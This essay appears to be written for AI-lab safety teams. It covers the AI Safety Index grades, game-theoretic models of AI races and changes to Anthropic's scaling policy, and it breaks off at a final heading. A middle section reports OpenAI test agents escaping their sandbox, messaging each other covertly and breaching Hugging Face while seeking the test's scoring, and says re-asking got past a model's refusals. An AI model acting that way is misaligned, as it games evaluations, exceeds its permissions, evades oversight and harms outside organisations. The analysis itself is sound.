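A company's safety framework sets out the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches certain capabilities. The parts worth reading explain how the company will measure those capabilities and who can stop a release. A panel of outside experts for the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override its Safety Advisory Group. The panel could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment against executives' wishes, and it found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind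 and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger line. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. A framework is therefore evidence of a company's present intentions, and is worth comparing with the previous version.

A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model. The developer chooses the tests, so what the card omits can be as informative as the results. The panel found no data from xAI on whether its models can carry out AI research, a capability that could speed up everything else. It credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment.

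Governments can check some of this by testing the models. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, it helped with offensive hacking, and its safeguards blocked nothing. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but asking again a few times got past the refusal. AISI explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that anyone with the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse. So publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities is itself a decision about how careful to be. Chinese companies publish weights most often, but OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models, though not their strongest ones.

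Supporters of open-weight AI can cite an example from July, when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

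### The AI Safety Index

The Index is the broadest comparison of developers' safety practice, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and test results up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a questionnaire. Seven reviewers then graded each company in each area against a fixed standard, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. In the table below, "existential safety" means preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The table omits the sixth area, governance and accountability, to save space.

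| Company | Overall (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D |
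| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | D- |

A company's country is a poor guide to its grade. The four companies with the highest grades are American-owned, but so is xAI, which ranked below two Chinese companies. Mistral, which is French and subject to the European Union's AI rules, came last. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, did better than Meta on current harms. But none of the three Chinese companies has published a full safety framework, and all three got an F for risk assessment.

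The reviewers attributed much of Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' leadership. They called leaving such matters to the government "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. That criticism is fair if the government has no adequate rules for such systems. But a company that obeys a binding rule may be no more dangerous than one that follows its own voluntary rule, especially since several companies have recently rewritten theirs.

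The Index's scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. Ten of the 37 indicators cover information sharing, and the evidence for the others is mostly public too, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the seven agreed. It also isn't neutral. It published the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments, and at least two of the reviewers lead campaigning organisations. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely would give less weight to existential safety, where six companies failed. Different weights would probably not move Mistral or DeepSeek near Anthropic, but the difference between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87 is too small to mean anything.

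The Index, published in early July, ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment for its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. It also advised the company to assess the risks of using a model internally before deploying it widely among its own staff and systems. Within days, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into another company.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. In one of the tests, ExploitGym, a model has to exploit security flaws. The models ran in a sandbox with reduced safeguards, presumably so the testers could see their full ability. The models had access to Artifactory, a program that stores software packages for other programs to fetch.

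According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were already using Artifactory in May to send one another messages, which nobody had intended. In early July, agents broke into Artifactory and caused an outage. They then found another, previously unknown flaw in it and got out of the sandbox. METR's investigators later counted about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

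Some of the attack ran on other companies' systems. An agent used a service that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing firm, had left open for anyone on the internet to run code. Modal's chief technology officer said that Modal's own platform had not been compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI also reported limited use of four accounts on outside services.

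The intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses to run code on the company's computers that process user-uploaded datasets. The agents then gained wider permissions and moved through the internal network, taking tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

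Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to the police and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

Explanations of what the agents were trying to do have changed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym. METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Either way, they were pursuing a good score by means nobody had approved. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously while it worked out what it could do.

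OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, after working with the security firm CrowdStrike. According to OpenAI's summary, the main cause was an internal-only research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so nobody outside the company could have placed it on a capability index or read a system card for it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the report's finding that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments.

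### What the incidents do to the labels

OpenAI was careless about this sandbox between May and July, even though it had a large safety staff and more varied tests than any competitor. After the breach, it let outsiders investigate and published a detailed account. A safety team that had judged OpenAI careful in June, based on its documents, would have been wrong about its handling of the sandbox, which mattered most in July.

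Anthropic, which has the best grade in the Index, made the same kind of mistake as OpenAI, though on a much smaller scale. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that a malicious package uploaded by Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

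A company's published incidents depend on how capable its models are, how much it tests them, how well it monitors them and how honest it is, as well as on how careful it is, so these cases don't show that the companies lower in the table are safer. A developer that never tests its models for hacking will have no agents escaping from hacking tests. One that keeps few logs may not notice an escape, and one that doesn't have to explain itself to anyone may not report it. To compare two companies' records fairly, an analyst would need to know how many test runs each had made and how closely it monitored them, and no developer publishes enough to work that out.

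A company's conduct before and after an incident is better evidence of how careful it is. OpenAI had about two months between the first unexpected messages and the breach, and the victim discovered the attack before OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. Both facts count against OpenAI, though its later openness counts in its favour. A safety team could keep the same record for every developer it watches: what warning the company had, how long it took to act, who discovered the problem, and whether the fix prevented a similar problem. It should rate each activity separately, because a company that is careful about releasing models may still test them carelessly.

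### Why a company misjudges its rivals

A company's staff know the reasons for a weak safeguard of their own, the argument that preceded it and the plan to improve it. They know only what a competitor publishes or what goes wrong there in public. This can make a rival look worse than it is. It can also make a rival look better by hiding problems; few people outside OpenAI, for example, could have known in June about the messages in Artifactory.

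Self-interest also makes it harder to judge who is ahead and how careful they are. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. It stresses the importance of American-designed chips, whose supply to China the US government limits. Those limits also hold back Anthropic's competitors, so although the argument may still be right, Anthropic would have a reason to make it even if it were wrong. China Daily, a state-run newspaper with interests of its own, called the American companies' talk of slowing down "a response to Chinese competition", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The Tom's Hardware article also notes that Chinese standards officials want AI development monitored because it may escape human control,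 which suggests that China is not indifferent to the danger.

A company that wants to keep building quickly will find it convenient to believe that its rivals are close behind and careless. Qian found a similar habit in Washington, where people told her that the United States should get further ahead before slowing down, but none of them could say how far would be enough. She argues that they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and treat single examples as typical. A safety team can guard against this by writing down in advance how long a lead the company would need to allow a delay, and what evidence would lead the team to raise a rival's rating.

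The team can also test its own judgement. Someone outside the team could remove company names and other obvious clues from several developers' frameworks and incident reports, including its own company's, and ask staff to grade them all by the same checklist. Staff will still recognise some of the documents. But if they grade their own company's documents much higher when they can see the name, the team should distrust the ratings it has already given to rivals.

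## Predicting how rivals respond to one company's caution

The estimate of the downside of a six-week delay assumed that company B would keep the same speed. But B might speed up because A's delay gives it a chance to win. It might also slow down because A is no longer pressing it, or take the delay as a hint that its own model has the same fault. Direct evidence about how AI companies react is scarce, so most predictions come from game theory, which works out what each party would do if it chose its best response to the others' choices.

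### A race between two teams

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that was published in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

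A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds another team's safe win. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins safely, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth just under s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s. The second team therefore stays behind as long as

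s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. This matches the formula in the paper, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates. The game has other equilibria (outcomes that no team can improve on by changing only its own choice), in which the second team sets its safety needlessly low and forces the leader to lower its own too. But the second team never gains by doing so, which makes Δ/e the natural answer.

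The lead here is measured against the cost of safety. If complete safety would set a team back ten months, a two-month lead is 0.2. With that lead, the formula gives:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the second team could win only with a safety level below 0.3. Staying behind is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the team has no reason to try to win.

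In the paper, the teams choose their safety levels at the same time, but its payoffs also show what would happen if the leader bound itself to complete safety and the rival believed it. With the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the rival would overtake the leader by choosing a safety level just under 0.8, and it would have no reason to go lower. The chance of disaster would fall from 50% to about 20%. The leader would lose the race, but its expected payoff would fall only slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.48. With enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 20%, but the leader's payoff would drop from 0.2 to zero, so it would be much less willing to make the commitment.

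A third team can reverse this. Suppose it is exactly as capable as the second. Once the leader has taken itself out of contention, the other two race with neither ahead, and each cuts precautions to beat the other until neither takes any. Disaster is then certain, whereas it had a 50% chance while the leader was still racing. So company A's caution might help if only company B is close behind, but might do harm if B and a company C are equally capable. The capability estimates suggest that several American companies are within a few months of one another.

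This calculation depends on severe simplifications. In it, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, the team with the highest score always wins, and each team chooses only once. The teams also agree about how dangerous each choice is, whereas real developers disagree.

### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is a random value between 0 and a maximum, μ. With two teams, the gap between the best and the second best averages a third of that range. With five, it averages a sixth, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. When μ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners.

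They also compared three states of knowledge. Their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | Two teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, it is always safest for teams not to know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to catch up, and a leader that can see a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the case, as the last column shows. When skill matters little and enmity is moderate, knowing everyone's capability can reassure a leader that it has room to be careful.

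Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the best team always wins. In their model, a lead improves the odds of winning by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A state that is ahead by 0.2 after accounting for safety measures wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 10. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. When decisiveness is low, luck matters more, and the benefit of discovering that a rival's capabilities are far from one's own outweighs the danger of discovering that they are close.

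Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness is likely to be high for a technology that refines an existing one and low for one that still needs a new idea. Training a larger version of a known kind of model looks like a refinement, so publishing exactly how far ahead each developer is could be risky at present. But not knowing who is ahead calms people only if they don't exaggerate the threat. The paper cites Einstein, who wrote after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

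A longer lead may not always make a race safer either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state doesn't deploy unless it catches up. The model's other main result, as Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it, is that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. So a state that is losing to a bitter rival may gamble on deploying early. Armstrong and colleagues' formula leaves out this possibility, because in it a longer lead can only increase the leader's safety.

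### When one developer's mistake is enough

The teams in Armstrong's model take full precautions when there is no enmity between them. Real developers could be on excellent terms and still cause a disaster through the unilateralist's curse, because only one of them has to misjudge an AI model. If each of n developers independently has a chance p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

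| Chance of error for each developer | 2 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |

A modest safety improvement that spreads to other developers can reduce the overall risk more than a large one that stays in one company. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 41%. If company A cuts its own chance to 1% and the others change nothing, that falls to 35%. If all five halve their chance, it falls to 23%.

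These totals assume independent errors. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that all five developers make the same error, plus enough separate error to bring each developer's total chance of error to 10%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then about 28%. The shared error is harder to deal with, though, because asking a competitor for a second opinion won't reveal it.

Second opinions do help with errors that developers make independently. Suppose that a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that each developer judges correctly nine times out of ten. If company A judges the model safe, it should be 90% confident that it is. That confidence should fall to 50% if one other developer has independently judged the model dangerous, and to 10% if two have. A company that finds itself alone in wanting to release a model should therefore treat that as evidence against the release.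 It can do this only if it knows what the others concluded and that they weren't holding back for some other reason, such as a shortage of chips.

### Matching the least careful company

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models competition without a race to finish first. Each player decides how loosely to restrict its own version of a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown threshold it destroys everyone, so the chance of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. If the players survive, they compete for a prize, and those with looser restrictions are more likely to win it.

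Polborn shows that all players end up with the same restrictions, even if some care more about the prize than others. A player that is stricter than the loosest one can improve its chance of winning by relaxing its restrictions, without adding any risk. The player most eager to win therefore sets the common level alone, and everyone else matches it, including players that would have preferred much stricter limits.

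In Polborn's model, one company's caution has very little effect on the risk of catastrophe. If A and B start level and A alone makes its AI half as powerful, the chance of catastrophe stays the same. A's chance of winning drops from 50% to 11% if the contest moderately favours the stronger player, and to almost zero if it strongly favours the stronger player. In the opening example of companies A and B, A's repair lowered the total risk because the two AIs could fail independently. Polborn instead assumes that the same threshold applies to every AI, so if B's less restricted AI is harmless, A's would have been harmless too. Real faults probably include both independent ones and ones that depend on a shared threshold.

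When catastrophe becomes more likely in proportion to looseness, Polborn's formula for its probability in the best equilibrium is

1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)].

N is the number of players, and π is the value of the prize to the most eager of them, compared with a loss of 1 from catastrophe. The last variable, α, measures how strongly the contest favours power. With α at 3, a player twice as powerful as its rival has eight times the odds of winning. If π is 0.1, even the most eager player minds catastrophe ten times as much as it values the prize. That fear restrains the players only when power doesn't decide who wins, so two players run a 7% chance of catastrophe with α at 3 and a 42% chance with α at 30.

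For five players, the figures are 4% and 32%. Two competitors are the worst case, provided that neither values winning more than it fears catastrophe, because a small gain in power is less likely to change who wins in a larger field. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. It finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts some resources from safety to speed, which makes catastrophe more likely. So Polborn's own work doesn't support a general claim that more competitors make the race safer.

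His first model also always has an equilibrium in which everyone drops all restraint. If the players choose in turn, however, they can avoid it and settle on the best equilibrium. A company that visibly commits first could therefore lead the others to the safest level their incentives allow, but not to a stricter one. In the model, no player starts with a lead, and there is no disagreement about where the danger begins.

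### An experiment with paired competitors

These models assume that developers calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In every round, each participant chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more each round, whatever the rival did. From the sixth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew how long it would last.

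Whoever had gone further won a prize much larger than the earnings from any round, but the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafely, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants could see the rival's last choice, position and accumulated risk.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%. A separate test of their willingness to take risks also did not predict how they played. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that participants copied their rivals. Among participants who were level with their rival and had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just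 chosen unsafely.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, participants who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development. This result was barely statistically significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After participants had made an unsafe choice themselves, being ahead was no longer associated with more caution. The researchers warn that these associations don't establish causation.

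The copying result bears more directly on company A. If B's managers behave like the participants, they are more likely to choose safety after seeing A do so, which is more encouraging than what Polborn's model predicts. But a participant's recklessness could ruin only that participant, whereas the main worry about AI races is that one developer's recklessness could harm its rivals and everyone else. The participants were also individuals risking small sums, without investors or a board. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, funded Han, though the paper plainly reports which of its own predictions failed.

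### Three companies and the White House Accord

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) tries to measure how much each incentive adds to the race. Its model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. Safety research gets a fixed 5%. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future value of all three, and a company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

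Gan takes the starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, get through the period in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they followed the shared rule that maximised their joint value, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. These figures are outputs of one scenario, not forecasts of how any real company will behave.

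To explain the difference, Gan works out how much safety a company must gain before it accepts another month's delay. The gain is a reduction in cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough to make up for having to wait. A racing company requires 8.3 points, which consist of:

- 0.25 points for the wait itself;
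- 0.5 points because the company counts only a third of the danger it creates, the rest of which falls on its two rivals;
- 7.5 points because a month's delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

Gan shows that how much the contest seems to explain depends on whether it is removed before or after companies start counting all the danger they create. If the contest is removed first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement a common rule would bring. If companies first count all the danger they create, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards brings only 39% of the improvement. The average of these two shares is 65%. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average is 44%, and the uncounted danger matters more than the contest.

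The result is also partly circular. Gan assumes how fast the companies race, then sets the strength of the contest at whatever level would make them choose that speed. The contest's share is what remains after the model has accounted for the other motives. Real companies might also race because they expect little danger or because their staff enjoy the work, and the calculation would attribute that to the prize. The method fails if the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed.

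Gan also considers what happens if one company slows down alone. If it almost stops capability research, its rivals cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three companies. If the company cuts its capability research only to 10% of its computing power, its rivals cut theirs to 46% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 68%.

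Rivals' responses to small acts of restraint are harder to predict, because even the direction of the response depends on the size of the prize. When one company slows, its rivals become more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they have a reason to slow down too. But in a crowded field, better chances also make each extra month of speed more useful. Gan finds that rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a company keeps without winning it, where N is the number of companies, and speed up if it is worth less. For two companies that threshold is 0, so the other always slows. For three it is 3, which is the ratio Gan assumes, so the rivals don't respond to a very small change. For five it is 15. Nobody knows the real ratio, so a safety team shouldn't tell its leadership that the model predicts either response to a short delay.

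The paper applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model each company gains as much as before from going faster. If the audits led every company to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the racing companies would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. It would fall to 4% if the companies also followed a common rule on speed.

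Something similar happens if audits make safety research more productive. If research became 25% more productive and the companies didn't change speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies respond by racing faster, so it falls only to 66%. The faster racing cancels about a quarter of the benefit, leaving a reduction of nine percentage points.

Gan's model can't show whether the accord's audits will work as intended or whether companies would keep a voluntary promise to slow down. Gan says they wouldn't, but companies in the model choose a speed once and keep it, so none can punish a rival for breaking a promise. The model also leaves out revenue from customers during the race, and losing that revenue is one of the main reasons a company might find a delay too expensive.

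### What a safety team can move

The variable closest to a safety team's work is how much progress developers give up for safety. In Armstrong's model, a method that halves this loss for both teams has the same effect as doubling the leader's lead. With a lead of 0.2, it reduces the chance of disaster from 80% to 60% if enmity is 1, and from 50% to zero if enmity is 0.4. Gan's figures suggest that faster racing would offset some of this reduction, so a safety team should allow for that if it promises its leadership a large reduction in total risk.

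Most of these models assume that developers agree on the danger, but they plainly don't, and their beliefs about risk affect how they respond to a rival's caution. In Gan's less dangerous scenario, a month's delay at racing speed removes only about a fifth as much hazard as in the main one. If B believes in the milder scenario, it will see little point in waiting, however friendly it is. RAND, a research organisation, has modelled the decision to accelerate as depending on perceived benefits and perceived risks, and suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. Polborn's result indicates that the developer most willing to take risks is the one to persuade, since the others follow it, so a demonstration that impresses only companies already worried would change little.

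A company's leadership can partly control enmity. Bova and colleagues studied a pledge by all competitors to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, which makes losing less painful. Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.4, and the winner must donate half the prize to causes that the companies value at 60% as much as winning themselves. The pledge then raises the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.64 even after the donation, because it is much more likely to survive to enjoy the rest. This calculation assumes that all competitors sign and that the winner pays, though a company with such a powerful AI might be able to avoid paying. A safety team can't make the pledge itself, but it can propose one and do joint research with safety staff at rival companies.

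Sharing information needs the most care, because its effect depends on what the information is about. Evidence that a kind of model is dangerous helps other developers avoid the same mistake, but exact knowledge of who is ahead can make a close race worse. Yet Gan, citing Fudenberg and Koh, notes that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. In Gan's own model, companies slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish every capability finding at once, because nobody can then get ahead. No company does this, and the findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not account for. A safety team can usually publish a fault, a test and a repair without revealing how far along its company's next model is.

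The size of the prize strongly affects the race, but it is largely outside a safety team's control because customers, investors and governments determine it. In Gan's model, halving the advantage of arriving early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, a larger reduction than a fivefold increase in safety research produces. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that in a large enough market, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off.

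A safety team can't choose the number of rivals either. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, but mergers are up to owners and competition authorities. The models also differ on whether merging would help. Going from three companies to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53% in Gan's model, but makes the remaining two more reckless in Polborn's.

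## Deciding whether to hold back alone

Company A's leaders can't learn from the race models whether rivals would slow down or speed up if it waited, but they still have to choose. Anthropic chose to stay near the front. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, the company calls this "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

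### The argument for staying at the frontier

A careful company's bet on building advanced AI instead of holding back succeeds only if others will build powerful AI anyway and having it at the front makes the outcome safer. The company must also be able to use its lead for safety work when the danger becomes acute, and its participation must not speed up the race by much.

Other companies would almost certainly keep building advanced AI if Anthropic closed tomorrow, since several are within months of it. But they might take longer, and a delay of three years, for example, could make AI safer by allowing time for more safety research and perhaps some laws. The expectation that others will build it anyway is also partly self-fulfilling if it leads every careful company to keep building. Karnofsky replies that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity,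 so they would keep building even if others stopped.

Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Thezvi answers that the United States has other ways of restraining China and enough of a lead to take precautions. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined it. The answer matters because a company should keep trying to make a joint pause feasible if it thinks one would be good, but otherwise has no reason to try.

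A careful company can make the outcome safer by publishing methods that others copy and by showing that precautions are affordable, but its own model might cause the catastrophe. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Thezvi sees no explanation of why the company would realize this in time. Amodei concedes that a company can also influence others when it is behind them, though less powerfully. Company A could therefore release strong models a few months after its rivals and still keep some of its influence. Nobody has measured how influence declines as a company falls further behind, so how much it would keep is a guess.

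The plan to use the lead later assumes that the company will recognise when to do so. Anthropic's experience suggests that it may not. In May 2025, the company switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its newest model gave novices little help with chemical or biological weapons. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months later, and after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If other dangers appear as gradually, there will be no obvious time to stop. A company can instead use its lead a little at a time, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay, but it then has to race to rebuild the lead after each delay.

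The fourth premise is the hardest to defend alongside the second. If Anthropic is influential enough to change its rivals' safety practices by competing for staff and customers, the same competition probably makes them hurry. Amodei concedes that being ahead makes rivals hurry, so Anthropic must argue that its effect on their safety practices outweighs its effect on their speed.

Suppose company A's example lowers the total chance of catastrophe by three percentage points, but competition from A brings dangerous AI forward, and each lost month of preparation adds half a point of risk. If A brings dangerous AI forward by six months, the two effects cancel. A's participation lowers the overall risk by one point if the loss is four months, and raises it by one point if the loss is eight. These numbers are invented, and no measured ones exist.

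### Whether investors turn a careful company against slowing down

Staying at the frontier costs more than a company can raise without investors, and investors expect growth. A careful company may therefore come to oppose the slowdown it once wanted, and have a lot of money to spend opposing it. Its staff may also own shares. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, and settled at around $1.3 trillion. At the lower value, a 1% fall in the share price costs shareholders $13 billion. Karnofsky also has a personal interest, since he is married to Anthropic's president.

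Anthropic can reply that it announced its delayed training run shortly after the stock market debut, when investor pressure was strong. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Thezvi agrees that it sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances occasionally leave it no choice.

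Amodei has also called for laws that would slow AI development. This is weaker evidence against the charge, because a law that binds every competitor harms Anthropic less than holding back alone, and might protect its position. The evidence would be stronger if the company supported a restriction that hurt it more than its rivals, or kept supporting one after its share price fell.

### From the 2023 pledge to version 3.0

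Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of capability with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

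The pledge always had an exception. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research organisation GovAI, describes how it widened. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, from October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. This exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding.

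Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some of its future obligations, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models, into recommendations for the whole industry.

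Williams and Freund explain that this reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had weaker ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference is greatest when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, because it now keeps the weaker safeguards in that case instead of the stronger ones.

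### What Anthropic still promises

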